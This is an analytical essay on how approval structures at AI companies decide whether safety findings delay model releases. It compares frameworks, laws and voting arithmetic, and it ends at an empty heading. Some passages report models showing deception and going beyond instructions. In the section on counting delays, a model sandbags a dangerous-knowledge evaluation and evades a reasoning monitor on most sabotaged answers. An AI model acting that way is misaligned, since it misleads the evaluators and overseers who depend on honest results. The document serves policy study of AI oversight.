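# How Decision Structure Inside AI Companies Affects Whether Safety Checks Delay a Release

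## What a release gate is and three ways companies decide

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions.

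A release gate is a check that an AI model must pass before its developer releases it, where someone has the power to delay, restrict or cancel the release if the check goes badly. A gate holds when a safety finding changes what happens to the release, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies also delay launches because a model performs poorly or costs too much to run, or because a government orders them to wait, but those delays don't count as a gate holding, even if the public ends up safer.

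Many developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have promised in writing to operate such gates. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it does when a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of the twelve frameworks, lists conditions for halting a release in nine of them. A person or a committee still has to stop the launch, often with a date already set and competitors close behind, so how a company makes decisions may matter as much as the quality of its tests.

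### From a trained model to a public release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a convenient example because it lays out the steps in order. In May 2026, OpenAI still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The framework concerns "severe harm", which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and the Critical threshold if it opens an unprecedented one.

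Staff first run automated tests, each with a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. They try to draw out the model's full ability, for example by using a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests. If the scores leave doubt, they can add slower work such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.

People still have to interpret the results, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates (a system card is the report a company publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards). On a set of virology questions, GPT-6 Astra scored about 56%, above the warning score of 31%, which is roughly what a strong human expert achieves. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored about 41%, below the warning score of 54%. On a third test, with a warning score of 80%, it scored 63% if refusals count as failures and 90% if they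 count as successes. OpenAI counted them as successes and treated the model as High in biology as a precaution. That seems right, since a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. Still, whether the model exceeded the warning score on the third test depended on how someone chose to count refusals.

Staff then compile the scores into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. A model over a threshold also gets a Safeguards Report, which matches each way the model could cause severe harm with the protections against it, gives the evidence that those protections work, and estimates the remaining risk.

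The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. Cancelling the release outright is not one of the listed options. When OpenAI announced the framework, it wrote that the group's guidance "goes to OpenAI Leadership for final decisions". A committee of the board oversees those decisions.

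A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards or switch off access after release. OpenAI, for example, has committed to reviewing its safeguards when it finds reasonable evidence that they are failing. But anyone can download an open-weight model, and the company cannot recall the copies, so nearly all the protection has to come before the launch. When OpenAI postponed such a model in July 2025 for further safety tests, its researcher Aidan Clark gave this reason: "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

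The outcome is often a restricted release, which falls between blocking the model and releasing it fully. The company limits who gets the model or what it will do for them, whereas a full release offers all customers the model with its normal abilities. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations, promised it to paying customers within days, and kept its strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This counts as a gate holding because the limits resulted from a safety finding that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A launch staggered only to reduce the load on a company's servers may look similar from outside, but it doesn't count because the reason for the delay is unrelated to safety.

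A company may use a model internally even if it never releases it to the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it, and found in April 2025 that governance of the practice appeared to be absent. A gate that applies only to public release does not cover this use. OpenAI has since added an earlier gate. Before its staff could use GPT-6 Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developers intend, and then go through a period of restricted deployment.

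A company can cancel a release and still use the underlying model. OpenAI dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra but will keep using the same base model for later versions, as Jackson reported in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026).

Pauses in training are harder to classify. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and had put its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. Such a pause comes before there is a release to approve, and it counts as a gate holding only if the pause, or the finding that prompted it, changes a release or its date.

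### Three structures

Whoever decides can mistakenly release a model that the company should have held back (an unsafe approval) or hold back a model that was safe to release (a needless delay). Decision structures differ in which mistake they make easier.

In a consensus-seeking structure, several people or bodies must agree before a release, so each of them can block it. For example, a developer and a partner company that sells its models might both have to sign off, and the model waits if the partner's reviewers are uneasy. This can catch more problems, because one reviewer may notice what another misses, and a single worried reviewer is enough to stop the release. But when responsibility is shared, each reviewer may assume that the others have looked properly, and objecting alone is unpleasant, so a model can be released with everyone's approval even though nobody has really examined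 it. How much extra vetoes help depends heavily on whether the reviewers judge independently.

A founder-centric structure leaves the final decision to one founder whom others can hardly overrule or remove. For example, a founder with most of the voting shares may listen to the safety team and then pick the launch date. Shareholders may complain about revenue lost to a delay, but they cannot replace the founder with someone more eager to ship. The founder can also override every objection to a release, so the gate is about as strong as one person's concern about the risk in question, which may change from year to year.

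Under a divisional structure, product units decide on their own launches, subject to review by a central function. A search division might decide when to add a chatbot to its search page after a central safety team has commented. Amazon's published policy is somewhat similar. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes it as saying that when a model crosses a critical threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". The people who build a product know best how customers use it and where it breaks, which is a serious argument for letting them choose the protections. But they also tend to earn their revenue and promotions by shipping it, and a central reviewer may see little beyond what they choose to show.

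Real companies mix these forms. OpenAI's framework has a committee of several leaders, which resembles consensus, but the company's leadership can reject the committee's advice. A founder with full control may leave most launches to product divisions and step in only for the large ones. The labels are therefore safer to apply to particular decisions than to whole companies.

### Four questions about any launch

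Four questions bring out how a given decision worked, whatever the organisation chart looks like.

A person has a veto over a release if it cannot go ahead while they refuse. The power to object is weaker. Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can raise a concern about a possible violation, and the Safety Advisory Group can find the safeguards inadequate, but in both cases leadership can still decide to go ahead with the release.

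The burden of proof determines whether a release needs evidence that it is safe or a delay needs evidence that the release is unsafe. At OpenAI, it can fall on either side. Once a model reaches the company's High threshold, the advisory group may recommend release only if it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient, which puts the burden on those who want to launch. If the automated scores stay below their warning levels, the group may recommend no further action, and anyone still worried has to find a reason to keep investigating. The group also promises to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". In August 2026, doubt alone was enough for OpenAI to slow GPT-6 Astra, because the company told Axios it could not rule out critical cyber abilities (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

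Formal authority is the right to decide under rules or contracts. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and it often lies with whoever has the information. A chief executive who has the final say but reads only a two-page summary from the team that wants to launch has formal authority but little real authority. At OpenAI, the advisory group receives the full reports, employees can ask for a summary (with limits for highly sensitive material), and the public gets an account that the company may redact. Outside evaluators can also run short of time. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, examined how easily people could monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning but could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent.

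The question of who decides whether the gate applies at all is the easiest to overlook, because a check that nobody starts leaves no result to argue about. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release externally, but it covers incremental updates only where they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The advisory group decides unclear cases. This is circular, because somebody has to notice the unexpected increase before running the full tests that would measure it. If the product team makes that first judgement, the gate depends heavily on the team with the strongest reason to call an update minor. OpenAI had a similar problem in its own research, where it concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest and left out some of the training and other runs in which models used tools. It widened the coverage in summer 2026,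 after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Why delays are hard to count

The counts of how often each structure delays a launch are not good enough to compare the structures.

Many delays probably never become public, because a company that hasn't announced a release date can move it without telling anybody. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) called the August slowdown possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns, but earlier cases may have gone undisclosed. Even the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra came out through the *Wall Street Journal*, and OpenAI confirmed it later the same day. Nobody outside these companies knows how many other models they have dropped without press coverage.

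Announced delays have the opposite problem, because a company can gain from them. Calling a model "too dangerous to release" also implies that it is very powerful. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI made its August pause public days after its rival Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. Both companies were preparing for expected stock market listings. Jackson expected people to dismiss the September cancellation as a publicity stunt but doubted that it was one, because many people in the industry sincerely believe in the dangers, investors had been reacting badly to safety news, and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models. The news also broke at a bad time for OpenAI, one day before its annual developer conference, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels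 New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). These points make a pure stunt unlikely in that case, but publicity may still affect which delays a company announces and how it describes them.

Differences in testing also distort the count, because a company that tests little will find few reasons to delay. Of the nine companies whose policies contain conditions for halting a release, seven also commit to drawing out a model's full abilities when they test it. The other two, Naver and xAI, make no such commitment, and a company cannot halt a release over an ability that its tests have not revealed. Even thorough testing can miss abilities if a model deliberately underperforms. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sabotaged answers,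 though it had caught nearly all of them with an earlier model.

A company can have few delays and still be careful. OpenAI has committed to start working on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before formally deciding that it has. If the safeguards are ready in time, the model is released on schedule and the company records no delay, just as it would if it had never run the tests.

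## Who decides, according to the companies' own documents

Counts of delays provide little evidence about decision structure, but the companies' written policies at least establish who has formal authority over a release and who can overrule that person.

The table shows the approval chains at seven companies. OpenAI's row follows its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. Most of the other rows rely on the quotations and findings of Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and on *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The last five rows describe frameworks from 2025, which those companies may have changed since. Anthropic's row follows version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, with one later change. A dash means that Stelling and colleagues' results name no person or body for that role.

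| Company | Who recommends or reports | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Reach before public release | Main exception or discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board | Covers major new agents used only inside the company | Can lower safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them |
| Anthropic | Staff, in reports on abilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision | Conditions for halting development | Dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026 |
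| Google DeepMind | – | Unspecified "appropriate corporate governance bodies" | – | Conditions for halting development | Can weigh added risk relative to competitors |
| Microsoft | – | Senior executives with delegated authority | – | Conditions for halting development | Qualitative thresholds, for "flexibility" |
| Amazon | Evaluation team, if a model exceeds a threshold | Report goes to the development team's senior vice president, the chief security officer and legal counsel | – | Conditions for halting release only | Development team applies "appropriate safeguards" |
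| Meta | Leaders from several disciplines | A leadership team | – | Stops development at the critical threshold if it cannot reduce the risk | Thresholds count only what a model "uniquely" enables |
| xAI | – | – | – | Conditions for halting release only | Thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" |

### One decision-maker at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's framework, one person accepts any remaining risk and makes the final decision on release. The framework calls this person "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, who serve one-year terms, and picks its chair. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the members don't all have to agree. If the group is slow or reluctant, leadership can decide without it, and OpenAI states that the group "does not have the ability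 to 'filibuster'".

This rule is reasonable because a committee that could block a launch by never reporting could veto it without giving reasons. But the rule also makes the group's influence depend on how uncomfortable it is for a chief executive to overrule a written recommendation. OpenAI has promised to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and the board's safety committee can demand reports, so an override would leave a record, which probably helps the group more than any formal power it has.

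The board comes last in the chain and can reverse a decision or order a different course. This power is weaker than a required signature, because the directors have to learn of the decision and act on it, perhaps within days, whereas someone whose signature is required can just decline to sign. After OpenAI wrote the framework, it made agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that gave the board's safety committee firmer powers, including the power to halt releases.

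### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published another framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, meant to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The two frameworks apply side by side.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that tracks whether OpenAI keeps to its restructuring agreements, called the newer document a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. This is largely fair on decision-making. The older framework leaves judgements about thresholds and safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group. In the newer one, the advisory group's recommendations inform a written justification for accepting the risk, "as available and appropriate". A model with acceptable risk "may be approved" for internal use, but that sentence doesn't name who approves it. The document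 refers readers to the older framework's appendix for more detail on how OpenAI decides on releases.

The newer framework also covers internal use less fully. The Preparedness Framework applies to significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they substantially advance what AI can do. It also requires protections against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use of any model at the High level in cybersecurity. The newer framework mostly concerns models released to the public, and covers internal use "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

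The newer document contains weaker commitments about who checks for harms, but it covers smaller harms and more kinds of harm. It defines a risk as severe if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the older framework's. It also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had moved out of the Preparedness Framework.

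Control over changes to the text has also shifted. The advisory group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the newer framework and determines which are needed, though the advisory group may propose some. Material changes go to the board's safety committee and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary.

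The Preparedness Framework is overdue for revision. On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and the first signs that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, OpenAI said it would change the framework to combine its new safeguards for training and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. In September OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds to Astra, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, described a framework for the new training practices as work in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, described its safeguards during research, internal use and public release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December, so the decision chain of April 2025 remains in force.

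### Where the other companies differ

Anthropic's decision chain comes closest to a consensus-seeking structure. Under version 2.2 of its policy, reports on a model's abilities and safeguards went to both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive whose duties included "approving relevant model training or deployment decisions". If the release needed both approvals, either person could hold it back. However, Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer helped make the decision or only advised on it and challenged it.

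The two then shared their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. The trust also received the safeguards report and any feedback before Anthropic went ahead. This gives the trust the evidence in time to object, but no vote on the release. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). These powers affect the quality of the evidence more than the decision itself. The policy has gone through several further versions, and version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026.

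Amazon's decision chain is the most clearly divisional. The testing team must report any result above a critical threshold to senior leadership, specifically the senior vice president for the team that built the model, the chief security officer and the lawyers. The development team then applies the safeguards. The security officer and the lawyers sit outside that team, so the report reaches people without a product to ship. But because only results above the threshold must be reported, they may never hear about a model that scores just below it, or one that the testers failed to push hard enough.

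Microsoft delegates authority over risk to designated senior executives, and its framework is subject to independent internal audit. Whether this amounts to central review depends on the executives' position in the company, because one who also runs a product division would be reviewing their own launch. The audit might catch this, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether it examines the risks themselves or only whether staff followed the procedure.

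An outsider would struggle to say whom to hold responsible for a bad release at Google DeepMind or xAI. Google DeepMind refers to governance bodies without naming them, and Stelling and colleagues found xAI's procedure for deciding on releases vague. Both companies may have clear internal rules, but if those rules are ignored, employees and regulators can cite little in the published text.

The frameworks also differ in what they cover before public release. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, those of Amazon and xAI contain conditions for halting a release but none for halting development. The other five companies had both in 2025. A rule on development can stop a dangerous model before customers see it, but it may not govern what staff do with a model that has finished training. OpenAI's explicit coverage of internal agents is more useful for governing that internal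 use.

### When a competitor goes first

Several frameworks allow a company to take its competitors' releases into account. OpenAI's version is the most detailed. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements for that kind of ability. It must also judge that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

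These conditions apply when OpenAI formally lowers the requirements. But when the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI does not have to announce that judgement publicly. Competitors can therefore influence a release even if OpenAI never invokes the clause.

In the third version of its framework, Google DeepMind added a provision that allows it to justify a release by how much risk the model adds relative to competitors' models. Meta's thresholds have a similar effect because they depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a natural reading, a Meta model could fall below the threshold because another developer's model already enables the same scenario.

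The argument for such clauses is that holding back a model achieves little if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. This seems right for a single release, but every developer can reason this way, and each release then raises the baseline for the next. OpenAI's requirement to stay safer than the competitor limits this decline in standards but doesn't prevent it, since a company can remain slightly better than a rival whose standards keep falling. These clauses also put the burden of proof on whoever wants a delay. Someone who wants to launch can answer a worrying test result by pointing to another company's product, and the person who wants a delay then has to show that this particular model makes things worse.

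### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (the framework doesn't mention it) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and gave firm commitments higher scores than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher initially scored the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

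Three of the governance criteria concern the decision itself:

- **Risk owners:** does the framework make particular people responsible for managing the risks? Microsoft did best, with 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.
- **A management risk committee:** is there a dedicated committee of executives for these risks? G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% and Meta 25%. The median was zero.
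- **A go/no-go protocol:** are there defined rules for deciding whether to proceed? Ten companies scored at least 50%. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each got 75%, while xAI got 10%.

The other governance criteria include advisory bodies, audits, board oversight and protection for employees who raise concerns. On governance overall, Anthropic scored 49%, G42 38%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25%, Amazon 21%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. The remaining four companies scored between 7% and 23%. A framework that combined the best passage from each company would have scored 75%, so most of the weakness isn't due to a lack of known solutions.

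The companies scored much higher for describing how they make decisions than for giving anyone the job of challenging management, where seven of the twelve scored 10% or less. OpenAI had one of the highest scores, 50%, for its advisory group, but according to the study, leadership can make decisions without the group.

The study's main limit is that it grades companies' documents rather than their conduct. xAI scored 75% on commitments to publish information about risks, which put it among the top four companies, yet it released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a kind of system card), despite having promised to share evaluation results. Conversely, a company with careful practices but a short public document would score badly. The criteria also test whether a framework describes a process, so a badly designed process can satisfy them.

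The ranking has two smaller problems. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which the study discloses, and the study graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The scores are also hard to use for comparing decision structures. The criteria give credit for committees, risk officers and auditors because other dangerous industries use them, so a higher score doesn't show whether those bodies make an AI company more likely to delay a release.

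### What the law adds

Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking its published framework. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. It must explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, cover internal use of its models, and describe the internal governance that makes sure staff follow the process. The law lets the company choose who approves a release, so the final decision can rest with the chief executive alone.

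The EU Code, which a company can sign to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, is more specific about responsibility. Signatories agree to assign responsibilities at all levels of the organisation for overseeing systemic risks, managing them, monitoring that work and providing independent assurance. OpenAI's newer framework names companies and a board, but no individual executives. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for it in the EU, and the Irish company's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. A regulator can tell from this which company to contact, but not who in San Francisco could have stopped the launch.

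The Code also requires at least one risk tier that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI may already need a fourth tier to meet this requirement. It decided that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in its older framework, and the top cybersecurity tier in its newer framework uses nearly the same words as that threshold.

Penalties under SB 53 can reach $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. That is a small sum for a company in which the nonprofit's stake alone is worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain. Embarrassment and regulators' attention may deter companies more than the fine.

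It also matters which document the penalty applies to. OpenAI has designated the newer framework as its framework under SB 53, so breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may carry no fine. Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than its main policy. If a law penalises broken promises, companies have a reason to promise less in the document it covers. The more ambitious policy can still guide staff, but outsiders have less power to enforce it.

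### When a company breaks its own rules

OpenAI's release of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex led to an early dispute over compliance. According to Not For Private Gain, some critics claimed that the release violated California's AI safety laws, and it also raised doubts about whether OpenAI was following its Preparedness Framework.

The framework's cybersecurity rules show how hard such a claim can be to settle. For a model at the High level, they require safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". But the accompanying description of the risk refers to models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction. A critic could argue that the requirement covers every model rated High in cybersecurity. The company could reply that it covers only autonomous models, because they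 are the reason it exists. Both readings are possible, and OpenAI is the first to decide which one applies.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to "halt further development" of any model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not done so when Astra approached the threshold in August 2026. The company introduced new controls while training was paused, then restarted its largest run.

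Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising safeguards that its framework was meant to settle in advance. OpenAI could answer that it did specify new safeguards before resuming training, and that the halting rule doesn't say where it has to write them down. That answer may satisfy the wording, but improvising the safeguards still defeats much of the framework's purpose, because the people under pressure to resume training were also setting the standard they had to meet.

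Enforcement inside the companies depends heavily on employees reporting violations. OpenAI promises to investigate reported violations and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action", but lists no specific consequences. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic let staff report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and promised that complaints about that officer could go to the board. In February 2026, it expanded the reporting channels and added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

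Anthropic has also reported breaching its own policy. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and began tracking the gaps in its testing. It also extended the interval between tests to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work.

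## How approval rules trade unsafe releases against needless delays

Even a company that follows its own framework exactly will sometimes release an unsafe model, because reviewers make mistakes. How often this happens depends partly on how many reviewers have to agree. The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out this relationship for investment projects in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) and extended it to committees in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988). The same arithmetic applies to model releases.

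### The basic model

Each reviewer looks at a model and says only yes or no. A reviewer passes an unsafe release with probability q and a safe one with probability p, where p is greater than q. The reviewers are equally able, want the same thing, and make their mistakes independently. If a release needs at least k approvals from n reviewers, the chance that it goes ahead is

Σ C(n, j) xʲ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

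where x is q for an unsafe release and p for a safe one, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers out of n. The table uses q = 0.3 and p = 0.9.

| Rule | Chance of approval | Unsafe releases approved | Safe releases approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decider | x | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Both of two must approve | x² | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Either of two is enough | 1 − (1 − x)² | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Two of three must approve | 3x²(1 − x) + x³ | 0.216 | 0.972 |
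| All three must approve | x³ | 0.027 | 0.729 |

When either of two reviewers can veto a release, the first approves 30% of unsafe releases and the second approves 30% of those, so 9% go out. If one approval is enough, an unsafe release is blocked only when both reviewers refuse it, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so 51% go out. If at least two of three reviewers must approve, exactly two approve an unsafe release 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 18.9% of the time and all three approve it 2.7% of the time, so 21.6% go out.

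A second veto prevents 70% of the unsafe approvals that a single decider would make, but it nearly doubles needless delays, from 10% to 19%. With five vetoes, almost no unsafe release gets through, but the company holds back 41% of its safe ones. Requiring approval from two of three reviewers reduces both errors compared with a single decider, but it takes two more reviewers. This fits a general point in *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) that intermediate structures can achieve trade-offs that the extreme ones can't, but require consulting more people.

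The best rule depends on how common unsafe models are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Sah and Stiglitz show that a company should require more approvals when more of its projects are bad, or when the bad ones do more damage. If one candidate model in ten is unsafe, then with the numbers above, a second veto is worth having once an unsafe release is about four times as harmful as holding back a safe model. With three reviewers, requiring all three to approve is better than requiring two once an unsafe release is more than about twelve times as harmful. If only one model in a thousand is unsafe, a second veto is worth having only once an unsafe release is about 430 times as harmful.

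The severe harms in OpenAI's framework are so large that a model that might cause them seems to easily exceed even the highest of these ratios. For an ordinary update, the same vetoes would mostly delay harmless software.

Reviews also take time and money. In what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, reviewers work in sequence and each sees only what the previous one approved. In a committee, all reviewers assess everything at the same time. Reviewing in sequence takes less work but more time, and Sah and Stiglitz point out that delay can do more harm when competitors are moving, as in a patent race. A company in a hurry therefore has a reason to prefer simultaneous review or fewer reviewers.

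### Reviewers who repeat each other's mistakes

Two vetoes let through only 9% of unsafe releases because the second reviewer notices problems that the first missed. Suppose the second reviewer copies the first one's verdict with probability 0.8 and otherwise judges independently. An unsafe release then passes with probability 0.3 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.258, so the second veto blocks only one-fifth as many unsafe releases as before. Needless delays also fall from 19% to about 12%, because the second reviewer rarely objects to a release that the first approved.

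A safety committee that relies on the launch team's report can spot a weak argument or a result that contradicts the conclusion, but it can't spot a problem that the team never tested for. Adding more members who read the same report helps little. If the company wants the committee to work as a real second veto, it should give the members evidence that the launch team didn't select, such as raw results, findings from testers who report to the committee, or answers to questions chosen by an outside evaluator.

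Companies can also use AI systems as reviewers, but these systems make many of the same mistakes as each other. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether to approve factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. On a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical errors, open-weight models from different families averaged about 0.6. For repeated answers from the same model, the median was 1.00, and a majority vote of three answers was hardly better than one answer.

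These measurements don't show how strongly the errors of executives or safety researchers coincide, but the mathematics applies more widely. In Li and Hai's model, any positive correlation between reviewers' errors raises the rate at which a unanimous committee approves bad cases, and near-perfect correlation makes every voting rule equivalent to a single reviewer.

They also show that unanimous approval can be a warning sign when reviewers are more likely to err together on unsafe models than on safe ones. In an extreme example, ten reviewers err independently on a safe model, so all ten approve it about 35% of the time and exactly nine approve it about 39% of the time. On an unsafe model, they all rely on one report, which misleads all of them into approving 30% of the time and otherwise leads all of them to refuse. Exactly nine approvals therefore prove that the model is safe, because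 the reviewers never split on an unsafe one. Ten approvals are only weak evidence of safety, since they are almost as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one. Real committees won't be this extreme, but a chief executive whose safety committee has never had a dissenting member should probably ask whether the members are examining any evidence independently.

### Second attempts and skipped reviews

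Sah and Stiglitz assume that no reviewer evaluates the same project twice, but a launch team can resubmit a release after a refusal. If the team may submit it up to three times, and two new reviewers with vetoes judge it independently each time, an unsafe model gets through with probability 1 − 0.91³ = 0.246, which is almost as bad as with a single decider. The second and third attempts therefore remove most of the protection, though they also nearly eliminate needless delay, since over 99% of safe models get through.

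This matters for AI companies because a refusal is seldom final. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, can send a release back but has no listed option to cancel it. If the team fixes the fault before returning, the check has worked, and the reviewers are judging a safer product. But if only the evidence, the wording or the reviewers have changed, a later approval may not mean the product is safer. A safety committee can guard against this by keeping a record of earlier refusals and asking what has changed about the model. Its members can still judge independently of each other without treating each new attempt as the first.

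The same arithmetic applies to an industry. Sah and Stiglitz call an organisation a "polyarchy" if any one unit's approval is enough, and they describe an economy of many firms as roughly a "polyarchy of hierarchies". If five companies each have a similar unsafe model and require two independent approvals, each company has a 9% chance of releasing its model, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38%. One company's strict approval rule therefore protects the public less than it appears to, particularly if other companies may relax their safeguards after a competitor's release.

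Vetoes also can't stop a release that nobody reviews. If one in five unsafe releases skips review because someone has classified it as a minor update, the overall rate of unsafe approvals rises from 9% to about 27%, even if two excellent, independent reviewers check the rest. The choice of who classifies releases may matter more than adding a third or fourth reviewer.

### Approving despite doubts

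The discussion so far has assumed that reviewers vote according to what they find, but under a unanimity rule they may have a reason not to. Suppose again that one model in ten is unsafe and that a release needs three approvals. A reviewer who finds a problem should, on that finding alone, estimate the chance that the model is unsafe at about 44%. But her refusal changes the outcome only if the other two reviewers approve. If she assumes that they will, and that they judged independently, her estimate falls to about 8%. She may then decide that she is probably mistaken and approve the release.

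If all the reviewers reason this way, their doubts never affect the decision. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) developed this argument for juries. In its model, requiring unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common, and a larger jury may even be more likely to convict an innocent defendant. Sah and Stiglitz had also considered strategic reviewers, but only those who follow their own judgement or vote against it, and not those who approve regardless.

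*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) reaches the opposite conclusion for juries that can communicate before the vote or end in a mistrial. Under fairly general conditions, it then makes sense for each juror to vote honestly, and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule. A release committee seems closer to this case because its members can talk to each other and ask for another week of testing, though they may have little opportunity to do either if the launch is tomorrow. An 8% chance of catastrophic harm is far too high, so a reviewer who cares about the outcome should refuse to approve the release even if she thinks her colleagues are probably right.

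A company could also decide releases by majority vote while giving each committee member a veto. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, show that majority rules with veto power are better than the commonly used unanimity rule, in that some members gain and none lose. On a release committee, someone with moderate doubts could cast a no vote that counts against the launch without stopping it on its own, and keep the veto for serious findings.

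### Formal and real authority

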